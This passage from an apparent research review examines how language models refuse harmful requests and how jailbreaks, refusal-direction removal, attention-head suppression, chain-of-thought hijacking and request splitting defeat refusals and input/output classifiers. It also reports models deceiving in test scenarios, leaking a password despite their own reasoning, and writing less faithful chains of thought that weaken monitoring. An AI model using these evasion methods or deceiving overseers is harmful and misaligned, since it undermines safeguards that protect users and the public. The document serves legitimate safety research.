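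Two directions at right angles can still be part of the same mechanism, because later layers can turn activity along one into activity along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, in which intervening on one direction must leave the other unaffected, and found several directions that passed.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, also examined refusals unrelated to safety, such as declining a request that is incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. They computed a direction for each of eleven categories of refusal. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Despite these differences, strengthening any of the eleven had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The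 choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

Removing the safety direction, by contrast, made refusals on safety grounds collapse, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removal tests whether a model needs a direction in order to refuse, whereas adding one shows only that it can cause refusal, which many directions can. Barez and colleagues' warning that an intervention may find only one of several pathways applies here, since a developer who monitored or reinforced a single direction could miss the others.

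How much a model's refusals depend on one direction may vary with its training. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, compared versions of a small model whose pretraining data included different safety measures. When they removed a refusal direction, versions with only one or two measures lost many of their refusals, while the version with all the measures lost very few. Qwen3, a larger model from another developer, lost no refusals. The study used only 50 harmful requests per model, and it estimated the direction differently from Arditi and colleagues, so it may have missed the direction that Qwen3's refusals depend on.

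### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues' doubt about what their direction represents turned out to be important. According to *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found a harmfulness signal at the request itself and a separate refusal signal just after it. It also gave causal evidence that a jailbroken model can comply with a request while still representing it as harmful.

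In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) traced this split to particular attention heads. From about 10,000 attack attempts on two Llama models, they kept 554 cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. Under attack, some heads in the early layers stopped contributing to the refusal direction, while others in the middle layers contributed more. The researchers then suppressed eight of the early heads, with no attack in the prompt. Llama 3 8B went from refusing nearly all the harmful requests to answering 95% of them, and Llama 2 7B answered 82%. When the researchers instead suppressed about twenty heads chosen at random, the models answered only 4% and 10%, respectively.

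Yin and colleagues say that this route is sufficient for a jailbreak but may not be the only one. The surviving features, though called "robust", were also weaker under attack. By the paper's measure, their signal in the middle layers was 44% lower in Llama 2, and 28% lower in Llama 3, than for undisguised harmful requests.

It was still strong enough to be useful. On a measure where 1 is perfect, a detector that reads such features scored 0.853 for Gemma 2B across ten test sets, while the model's own refusals scored 0.470. For Llama 2 7B the gain was smaller, from 0.664 to 0.752. These tests are static, and their attacks target refusal, not the features the detector reads.

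*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a similar signal deep inside harmful answers. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the activations at that marker separated harmful text from harmless text, and did so more clearly as the answer went on. This changes how to read Qi and colleagues' result that safety training may affect only the first few tokens of what a model writes. The signal is still present long after those tokens, which suggests that the link between the signal and stopping is shallow, rather than the signal itself.

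### Other languages

Both kinds of account imply that refusals should weaken in languages that are rare in training data. In Wei and colleagues' view, a model's ability to understand a language can extend further than its safety training in that language. Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal let researchers ask more precisely whether the model fails to detect the harm or detects it but fails to refuse.

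Ifebi and colleagues translated 385 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart, into 18 languages and tested them on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They grouped the languages into four tiers by how much training data exists for each. For Llama 3.1 8B, translation alone succeeded about 8% of the time in the top tier, which includes English and Chinese, and more than 70% of the time in the bottom two.

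They then trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their activations. In the third tier, which includes Turkish and Swahili, the probes still worked well, scoring at least 0.85 where chance is 0.5. The activations encoded the harm but did not point far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In the fourth tier, the probes did worse, and for Yoruba and Zulu they came close to chance in the later layers. If this is right, the two groups of languages need different fixes. Strengthening the refusal direction might help with Turkish, but it could do little for Yoruba, because the model barely represents the harm in that language.

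This part of the evidence is correlational. Ifebi and colleagues measured where activations pointed in each language, but did not show that correcting them would restore refusals. Their success rates probably also overstate the danger in the rarest languages, because any answer that a classifier didn't label a refusal counted as a success. They discarded answers in the wrong language or with garbled characters, but an answer based on a misunderstanding of the request would still have counted. Llama's recorded success rate of 100% in Yoruba may therefore include many answers that would be useless to an attacker.

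### Defences built on these accounts

A good account of refusal should help people build better defences. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) started from a finding similar to Arditi and colleagues' on suffixes. Across three types of jailbreak and four models, successful attacks drew the model's attention away from the harmful request. In Gemma 2 9B, the median attention on the request during one type of attack fell from about 0.8 of its normal level to about 0.3. Their defence, Attention Sharpening, makes the model concentrate its attention on fewer prompt tokens.

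Hu and colleagues give two reasons why sharpening the model's attention should work as a defence. The model will refuse if its attention lands on the harmful request, and if it lands on the surrounding text, the model may overlook what the attacker wants and produce nothing harmful. Since the defence is supposed to succeed in either case, this rationale gives testers little idea of when it should fail. They compared the defence with others using jailbreaks that had already succeeded on the undefended models, so no attacker adapted to the sharpened attention.

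Circuit Breakers, which Zou and colleagues published in 2024, had a more ambitious rationale. It changes how a model processes harmful content internally. Yin and colleagues describe the training as rerouting the activations associated with that content. This is appealing because, if every harmful answer depends on such activations, the wording of the attack shouldn't matter, and developers don't need to anticipate each new jailbreak.

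Nasr and colleagues attacked Circuit Breakers with a language model that learned from its own attempts. The attack success rate was 100% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Their study also broke eleven other defences.

They attribute the problem to the training data, not the activations. They class Circuit Breakers with defences that learn from attacks generated in advance, and cite a precedent from image recognition. Training a classifier on a fixed set of distorted images did not protect it from new distortions. Searching for the most damaging distortion at every training step did help, but only against the kinds of distortion included in the search.

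The rationale for rerouting makes two claims. The first is that harmful answers depend on certain activations, and that rerouting these prevents the answers. The second is that the training examples are varied enough to catch all the activations that matter. The attacks' 100% success rate shows that at least one of these claims is false. If the attacked models wrote harmful answers even while the rerouting was active, the first claim is false. If the attacks worked through activations that training had never rerouted, the first claim could still be true, but the examples were too narrow. Nasr and colleagues recorded the models' answers but not their activations, so their result fits either possibility.

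The research on refusal makes it more likely that the rationale was incomplete than that its claim about the model was false. Models have several directions that control refusal, and an attack can disable a few attention heads while leaving other harm-related features active. A model may well have several routes to a harmful answer too, so a limited set of examples could block some and miss the rest. In that case, a developer could try to repair the defence by searching for the missed routes during training. If the claim about the model is false, a wider search won't help, and the defence needs a different basis. Recording the activations during successful attacks would help to settle which explanation is right.

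## Reasoning before answering

Most of the research on refusal directions used models that start answering immediately, so whether they refuse or comply is determined before the first word. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first. Researchers can make that chain longer or shorter without retraining the model, which lets them measure how much the reasoning contributes to safety.

### More computation, fewer successful attacks

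In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much computation the models used for reasoning. They did not train the models against these attacks or give them advance information about the form the attacks would take.

Many of the tests were deliberately artificial. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked part of the prompt, which the attacker controlled. The attack succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42, so it was clear what the rule required and whether the model had broken it. As the models reasoned for longer, the attack success rate fell towards zero, both for a static attack that fills the prompt with examples of the wrong behaviour and for an adaptive one in which another language model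 had up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. Instructions hidden in web pages also stopped working in most settings.

When the requests were for harmful help, though, the adaptive attacker succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues put this down to ambiguity. The attacker could remove the signs of bad intent from a request and ask for information that also has innocent uses, which OpenAI's policies may allow. The grader still compared the answer with the original request, so it may have counted some permitted answers as successful attacks.

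Two other exceptions are harder to explain by grading. Longer reasoning only slightly helped a version of o1 classify subtly distorted images. Attackers who could directly set the numbers that represent words inside the model succeeded nearly every time when there was no limit on those numbers, although ordinary users don't have that access.

Forty human testers tried to make o1-preview, running at five different levels of reasoning, break OpenAI's content policies. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three in between. Attacks found at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and about 20% of the time at the top three. Doubling an attacker's work is useful, but the testers still found 20 working attacks at every level.

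More reasoning helped the model resist attacks only on average. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in the median case. Some of those long chains seem to have been unproductive loops. One attack made o1-mini reason less and, as a result, fail more often.

The researchers didn't test why reasoning helps. They listed four conditions: the model must tell the parts of its input apart, a rule must exist, the model must know the rule, and it must apply the rule to unfamiliar cases. They believed that extra reasoning helps with applying the rule, and likened the model to a judge who does better with more time to think. They did not vary the four conditions one at a time, so their result is observed robustness, with grade 2 support on the tasks where the attacker adapted.

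### The OpenAI–Anthropic cross-evaluation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. One test combined 60 prohibited questions with about 20 jailbreak techniques. The jailbreaks generally failed against the reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and the two Claude models) and succeeded more often against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason before answering. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading many of the answers, OpenAI attributed most of that gap to mistakes by its automated grader.

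In another test, models were told to act as a maths tutor without giving away the answer, and were then pressed to give it away. Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched off beat Opus 4 with reasoning switched on by a wide margin. The score of GPT-4.1, which does no reasoning, rose above 0.75 when OpenAI put the rule in a developer message, which has a special status for its models. A clearer rule therefore helped even without reasoning. In thirteen scenarios designed to tempt models into deception, OpenAI found no consistent difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without.

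Anthropic's test results were similarly mixed. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved most robustly, but o4-mini, also a reasoning model, was among the models more likely to help with misuse.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because o3 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways, including their safety training. Switching reasoning on and off in one model is more informative. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's published figures, gives such a comparison for agents that operate a computer. Single prompt injections against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with extended thinking and 20.0% without it. The rates were 12.0% and 14.4% for Sonnet 4.6, and 0.43% and 0.39% for Mythos Preview, a later model. Extended thinking made little difference to Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, but whatever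 Anthropic changed between them cut the success rate by a factor of about 40.

### Three candidate explanations

One explanation is that the model recalls a written policy and applies it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training intended to produce this behavior. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without safety data. It shows the model the relevant policy along with each request and collects chains of thought that refer to the policy. It then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so the model has to recall the policy from memory. After that, it uses reinforcement learning with a grader that can read the policies.

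OpenAI justifies the method by arguing that earlier models had to answer instantly and infer the rules from examples. In its published illustration, o1 decodes a disguised request, identifies it as an attempted trick, cites the policy on illicit behaviour and refuses. This would address the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described, because the decoded request is in plain English, which safety training covered. If policy recall explains the robustness, reasoning should help most when the policy is clear and the model has learned it, and changing the content of the chain of thought should change the answer.

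A simpler explanation is that more steps give the model more chances to detect harm. If each step had an independent 1% chance of detecting it, the model would miss the harm 37% of the time after 100 steps and less than 1% of the time after 500. If only the number of steps matters, extra reasoning should help on nearly any topic, with or without a policy, and should never hurt.

The third candidate is the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* to explain why reasoning had helped so little with distorted images. They argue that a model can follow a defensive rule only if it can make sense of the input, so extra computation should help more when the components of the attacked input resemble the training data. Zaremba and colleagues had stressed that reasoning helps even on inputs far from the training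 data, but RICH implies that the benefit shrinks as inputs get further from that data.

RICH says when reasoning should help and policy recall says what the reasoning does, so both could be right.

### Is length enough?

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on twelve open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting it off at the limit or prompting the model to continue. One model, QwQ-32B, resisted about 35% of prompt injections with the shortest reasoning and about 75% with the longest. Its resistance to attempts to extract a secret from its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. Length made almost no difference to how models handled harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length.

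This is hard to reconcile with the idea that length is enough, since 16,000 tokens give a model plenty of room to identify a request as harmful. Wu and colleagues think reasoning helped with injections because their prompts included an explicit rule against following other instructions in the data, and longer reasoning let the model recognise and apply that rule. Harmful requests came with no such rule and are often ambiguous. This fits the policy explanation, except that the policy was in the prompt, so the gain evidently doesn't require a model that has memorised its developer's policies.

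Wu and colleagues also noticed that earlier work had assumed the attacker never sees the reasoning. When they counted a model as failing if unsafe text appeared anywhere in its chain of thought, whatever the final answer, longer reasoning made models less robust instead of more. The robustness of R1-Qwen-14B to prompt injection fell from about 90% with the shortest reasoning to below 20% with the longest. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20% to 40%.

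A longer chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to notice harm, but also more chances to reveal something it shouldn't, which helps an attacker. If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of revealing such information, a chain of 100 tokens has about a 1% chance of doing so, and a chain of 16,000 has about an 80% chance.

The reversal follows partly from the definition, because adding text to a chain can't remove what is already there. It doesn't show that long reasoning leads to worse decisions. In OpenAI's tests, Opus 4 wrote out a secret password in its reasoning while correctly deciding not to reveal it. That is good behaviour unless the chain is visible, in which case the password has leaked. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt-injection attacker usually cares only about the final output, so unsafe text in the reasoning may do no harm.

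Hiding the chain of thought is only a partial remedy. In a public competition, people extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can call tools while it reasons may also act before it reaches a final answer. When Wu and colleagues simulated this, Phi-4-reasoning's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

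Evidence from inside models counts more directly against the idea that longer reasoning makes them safer. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that reasoning models still have a refusal direction, but that long stretches of harmless reasoning weaken the activity along it and shift attention away from the harmful part of the request. The attention result resembles what Hu and colleagues found for ordinary jailbreaks. The unrelated steps made refusal less likely, whereas they would at worst have had no effect if every step were another chance to notice harm.

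General encouragement to reason also has little effect. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) studied false refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless request that only sounds dangerous. Telling fine-tuned models from four families to think step by step produced small and inconsistent changes. The form of the refusals in their training data, whether a statement of refusal, a rationale or both, mattered much more. Models trained on rationales alone answered many more of the harmless requests and still answered few harmful ones.

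### Inputs unlike the training data

McDonald and colleagues tested RICH on models that read both images and text. They started with the image test on which o1 had struggled. The distorted images fooled o1 46% of the time, and even with the most reasoning shown, they fooled it 39% of the time.

The researchers compared three related models, trained with no distorted images, some, or many. The attacker adjusted an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. The researchers added computation by repeating a defensive instruction in the prompt up to five times. Against a strong attack, this raised the average number of steps the attacker needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model trained without distorted images, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the model trained with the most. RICH predicts this pattern. However, repeating an instruction isn't reasoning, so the experiment bears only indirectly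 on chains of thought.

Their hypothesis also implied that the model with some training would benefit too if the distortions were weaker, since weaker distortions leave an image closer to ordinary training data. The number of steps rose from 18.8 to 27.2, but each figure has a standard error of about seven.

A test with actual chains of thought used 200 distorted images. Reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for the model with no special training, and by 9.5 and 11 points for the other two. McDonald and colleagues count only the 9.5- and 11-point gains as significant. But the difference between 6.5 and 9.5 points is six images, which is weak evidence that the models benefit differently. Two much larger models without the special training gained 0.5 and 5 points, so size alone didn't produce the benefit.

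The best evidence comes from InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a reasoning model that gained little robustness from thousands of extra tokens of reasoning. After researchers retrained only the part that processes images to cope better with distortion, longer reasoning improved robustness significantly, as RICH had predicted.

RICH explains less when the input is text. The harmful requests that Wu and colleagues used are mostly in ordinary language, which closely resembles training data, yet longer reasoning still didn't help. Familiar input may be necessary for longer reasoning to help, but it isn't sufficient. McDonald and colleagues assume the model has a defensive rule to follow, and it may lack one for harmful requests.

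### Where a reasoning model decides to refuse

Policy recall implies that the chain of thought affects the answer. The model might instead decide at the outset and then write a justification. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this on four open models with 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. They generated five chains of thought per request and five answers per chain. If the decision came before the chain, answers would vary as much within one chain as across chains. In all four models, fixing the chain made the answers much more consistent.

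They then took 32 requests per model whose outcome depended heavily on the chain, and regenerated the rest of the reasoning from successive points. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale where 1 is full compliance. The same sentences had similar effects on another model trained on the same teacher's outputs. In GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, the decision formed gradually over the chain.

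OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, while the DeepSeek model learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning and has no documented safety training of its own. The contrast fits the idea that training on policies produces real deliberation and imitation produces only the appearance of it. But the models also differ in size and in their use of reinforcement learning, and Yamaguchi and colleagues don't claim to have separated these causes.

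*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion from open models of moderate size. A model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning already strongly predicted whether it would refuse, which suggests little deliberation afterwards. This needn't contradict Yamaguchi and colleagues. Many requests produce the same decision whatever the chain contains, so an early prediction can be right most of the time, and the 32 requests came from the minority where the chain matters. Researchers also have to change the later text to find out whether it has an effect, because an accurate early prediction doesn't rule one out.

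In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused and steered the model's activations away from refusal, using a direction computed the same way as Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. They varied what happened to the chain of thought.

| Activations | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
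| Steered | Original | 39–43% |
| Steered | Removed | 70% |
| Steered | Rewritten during steering | 94% |
| Unchanged | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

Steering worked better with the original chain of thought removed, so the chain had been helping to maintain the refusal. A chain written under steering made the model answer nearly half the requests even after the steering stopped. Refusal in this model therefore depends on a signal in the activations and another in the text, and an attacker who disturbs only one often fails.

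The classifier that labelled the answers agreed with human judgement 86% of the time, so the gap between 39% and 43% means little, but the larger differences are too big for labelling errors to explain. A more important limitation is that Yang and colleagues swapped entire chains, which shows that the text affects the answer but not that the reasons in it do. The original chains tended to include ethical objections and the steered ones tended to leave them out, but the researchers didn't test whether removing only those objections would change the answer.

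In all four models Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, removing a refusal direction made the models comply more often, but less reliably than in models that don't reason, and typically reduced their performance on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Other work suggests that the reasoning text doesn't always strengthen refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes models whose refusal signal drops abruptly just as the reasoning ends, and traces the drop to particular attention heads. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identifies heads that support refusal by attending to an empty reasoning section. Removing them lowered refusal more than removing random heads did, so part of the refusal mechanism in these models works when there is no reasoning.

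A model can also learn to write about policies without reliably acting on them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models on policy-based reasoning written by larger ones. When a small model gave a harmful answer, its chain of thought usually still contained reasoning. In many of these cases, most of eight new attempts at the same request were safe. When the model answered harmfully, its activations were also closer to those of the model before this training.

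The researchers used this to pick whichever of the eight answers was least similar to the earlier model. Attack success fell by 28% to 35% on average across three test sets, while choosing at random changed it by less than 3%. The old behaviour had apparently persisted despite the new reasoning. This may be more likely with their fine-tuning method, which trains only a small set of added weights, and OpenAI's much larger models might differ.

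### Which explanation has survived

The idea that length is enough has fared worst. Harmful requests, unrelated reasoning and o1's own longest chains all count against it.

The evidence supports a narrower version of the policy recall explanation. Reasoning seems to help when there is a clear rule and the model uses the reasoning to apply it. The rule can be in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to have memorised it. This explains the large gains on arithmetic and prompt injection and the small ones on ambiguous requests. The chain-swapping experiments add causal evidence that the reasoning text affects refusal. But none of these studies ran the most direct test, which is to change a policy the model has learned and see whether its refusals change to match. Until someone does that, OpenAI's explanation of why o1 resists attacks is plausible but not established.

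RICH adds a condition that the policy explanation needs, which is that the model can make sense of the input. Unlike most explanations of defences, it also predicted in advance that a specific repair would make reasoning useful. This is a step towards grade 4 support, but only for images, and several of the other comparisons are too close to be convincing.

There is grade 3 evidence that the chain of thought helps control refusal in a few open models. In the large commercial models that produced the original result, researchers have still mostly observed the robustness without explaining it.

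### When the text becomes a poorer guide

OpenAI illustrated policy recall with a chain of thought in which o1 cites a policy and then refuses. Such examples are persuasive only if the text reflects how the model decides, which it doesn't always do. In OpenAI's tests of Claude, Opus 4's reasoning identified an attempt to extract a password and said the answer should be empty, but the model then revealed the password. In the deception scenarios, o3's reasoning usually included explicit plans to lie, whereas Opus 4's often avoided words associated with lying even though the model did much the same thing. OpenAI has since found GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought less revealing than its predecessor's.

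If this continues, a model's chain of thought will become weaker evidence that the model is safe and of what makes it safe. A model could cite the right policy out of a habit learned in training, as Pathmanathan and Huang's student models may have done. Monitors that read the chain of thought would also miss more misbehaviour.

Experiments that change the chain of thought are more reliable because they don't assume that the text accurately shows how the model decides. Researchers can hold the chain fixed, remove it or swap it for another, then count the refusals. If decisions moved out of the text and into the activations, swapping chains would change fewer answers, so repeating these experiments on each new model could give early warning of that shift. Monitoring the amount of reasoning would also still work. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a developer can flag unusually short chains,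 which may be a sign of an attack, and their results suggest flagging unusually long ones too.

Outsiders can't run the swapping experiments on most commercial models because, as Yang and colleagues note, developers don't release the unaltered reasoning. Developers have a good reason to hide it, since visible reasoning can leak secrets and harmful details. But hiding it means that only they can check whether the reasoning still controls the refusals.

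## Filters on inputs and outputs

Refusal training and reasoning both rely on the model itself to refuse harmful requests. A filter is a separate classifier that adds another check. An input filter reads the request before the model answers, and an output filter reads the answer before the user sees it, so a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals still has to get past the filters. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke included four detectors of this general kind. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are among the strongest filters in use. Anthropic has published two generations of them and designed the second after diagnosing how the first failed.

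### From request to blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built the first generation of these classifiers. The developers start with rules in plain English, which they call a constitution (a different document from the one that describes Claude's character). For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The developers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and adding known jailbreaks, then fine-tune language models to tell harmful examples from harmless ones.

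The input filter scores the request. After every token, the output filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate rises above a threshold, the system stops the answer.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, which can outnumber the real catches because nearly all conversations are harmless. Suppose 10 conversations in a million are harmful, and a filter catches all 10 but also blocks 0.05% of the rest. It will block about 500 harmless conversations, so about 98% of its alarms will be false.

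### What the first generation withstood

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype model guarded by a filter and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They had to extract answers to ten questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that met this standard for all ten questions. The most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six questions across all their reports. One report looked like a success at first, but the attack had exploited a software bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter was triggered.

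The filters provided most of the protection. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, the attack success rate was about 14% with only the model's own safety training, 2% with the input filter added and 0.5% with both filters. The 14% rate is low probably because attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them through.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which made it unusable. Sharma and colleagues then built a version with a longer list of permitted topics and recalibrated thresholds. It raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It also stopped more than 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Because that set of attacks was fixed, the usable filter had only grade 1 support, whereas the prototype had grade 2. Anthropic later reported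 in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that a bug bounty had produced one universal jailbreak.

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If ten steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Independence is the weakest assumption here, because an attacker can retry a failed step, and a method that works on one step is likely to work on others.

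### Reading the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses found through further attacks on the first generation. An attacker could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the request. The researchers attributed both weaknesses partly to the design, in which one filter checked only the request and another checked only the answer.

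The researchers replaced the two filters with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the request and then keeps checking the request and answer together as the model writes. This needed no special training, because the standard input filter worked well when they let it read the answer too.

If the diagnosis was right, attackers should find fewer ways through the new design. The researchers counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old design (18.7 per million) and 2 in 226,000 against the new one (8.8 per million), about half the rate.

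Counts this small are noisy. If the expected number of vulnerabilities is λ, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of finding exactly k as e^(−λ)λᵏ/k!. A 95% interval excludes any λ for which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, is below 2.5%. For two vulnerabilities, the upper limit solves e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 7.2. Dividing by 226,000 queries gives 32 per million. The table applies the same method to all four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

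| System | Vulnerabilities / queries | Rate per million (95% interval) | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 / 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 / 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 / 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

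The exchange classifier's interval covers nearly all of the separate filters' interval. Intervals can overlap even when the true rates differ, so a direct comparison is better. If the two systems had the same true rate, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three later designs together, which all read the request with the answer. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a split at least that favourable would occur by chance a little less than 5% of the time. These calculations treat the queries as independent, but one persistent attacker may send thousands, so the real uncertainty is larger.

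The comparison has other problems. The separate filters guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. But the old output filter was also a smaller model than the exchange classifier, and Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers are more robust. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from using a better model to classify the answers.

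Counting the two kinds of attack separately, before and after the redesign, would test the diagnosis more directly. Cunningham and colleagues report only totals. Their explanation is plausible and led to a sensible repair, but the evidence falls short of grade 3.

### The cascade and the linear probe

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the separate filters. To save money, the researchers used a cascade, in which a cheap first classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In the two-stage version, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average cost was about 1/3 + 1/10 = 0.43 times the cost of running the second classifier on everything. However, attacks that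 the first classifier misses never reach the second.

The final system's first stage is a linear probe, which reads the activations of the model it guards. At each token t it computes

p = σ(wᵀa + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

a is the list of activations at that token, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The term wᵀa multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns the total into a probability p that the exchange is harmful, so a total of −3 becomes about 5% and a total of 3 about 95%.

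A single odd token could set off such a probe, so the researchers average the totals over 16 tokens in training and use a similar running average in deployment. If one token scores 5 and the other fifteen score −3, the average is −2.5, which corresponds to about 8%, compared with 99% for the odd token alone.

Training is also difficult because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with sentences that could also open a harmless one, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag them. Training therefore gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. The probe then receives almost no penalty for scoring the opening of a harmful answer as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm anywhere in an exchange.

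The probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that even a small separate classifier would need about 20,000 times as many arithmetic operations per token. On roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4%, almost as good as the result for a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than either alone, apparently because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests.

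Anthropic argues that we can expect more from the probe because attackers can trick a model's final output but find it much harder to manipulate its internal representations. The 7,000 exchanges can't show this because nobody designed them to defeat the probe. Research on refusal gives the idea some support, since signals of harm often survive a jailbreak, but Yin and colleagues found that these signals were weaker under attack.

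In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the separate classifier's score at 0.45. The system refused 0.05% of traffic in a month of trial deployment. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first-generation system refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate designs also refused less than the final one. The reduction in computation is much clearer than the reduction in refusals.

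### What the attackers found

People attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. This is good grade 2 support, although the 95% interval still includes the first generation's rate.

The two-stage version had seemed to do well in the bounty programme too. No jailbreak found there got it to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But according to a footnote in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

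In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. The Institute had shared its results with both companies. In their defence, it noted that the attack took months of research, whereas Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. It also noted that it had used accounts that OpenAI had exempted from enforcement, and that repeated alarms would probably get an ordinary account banned.

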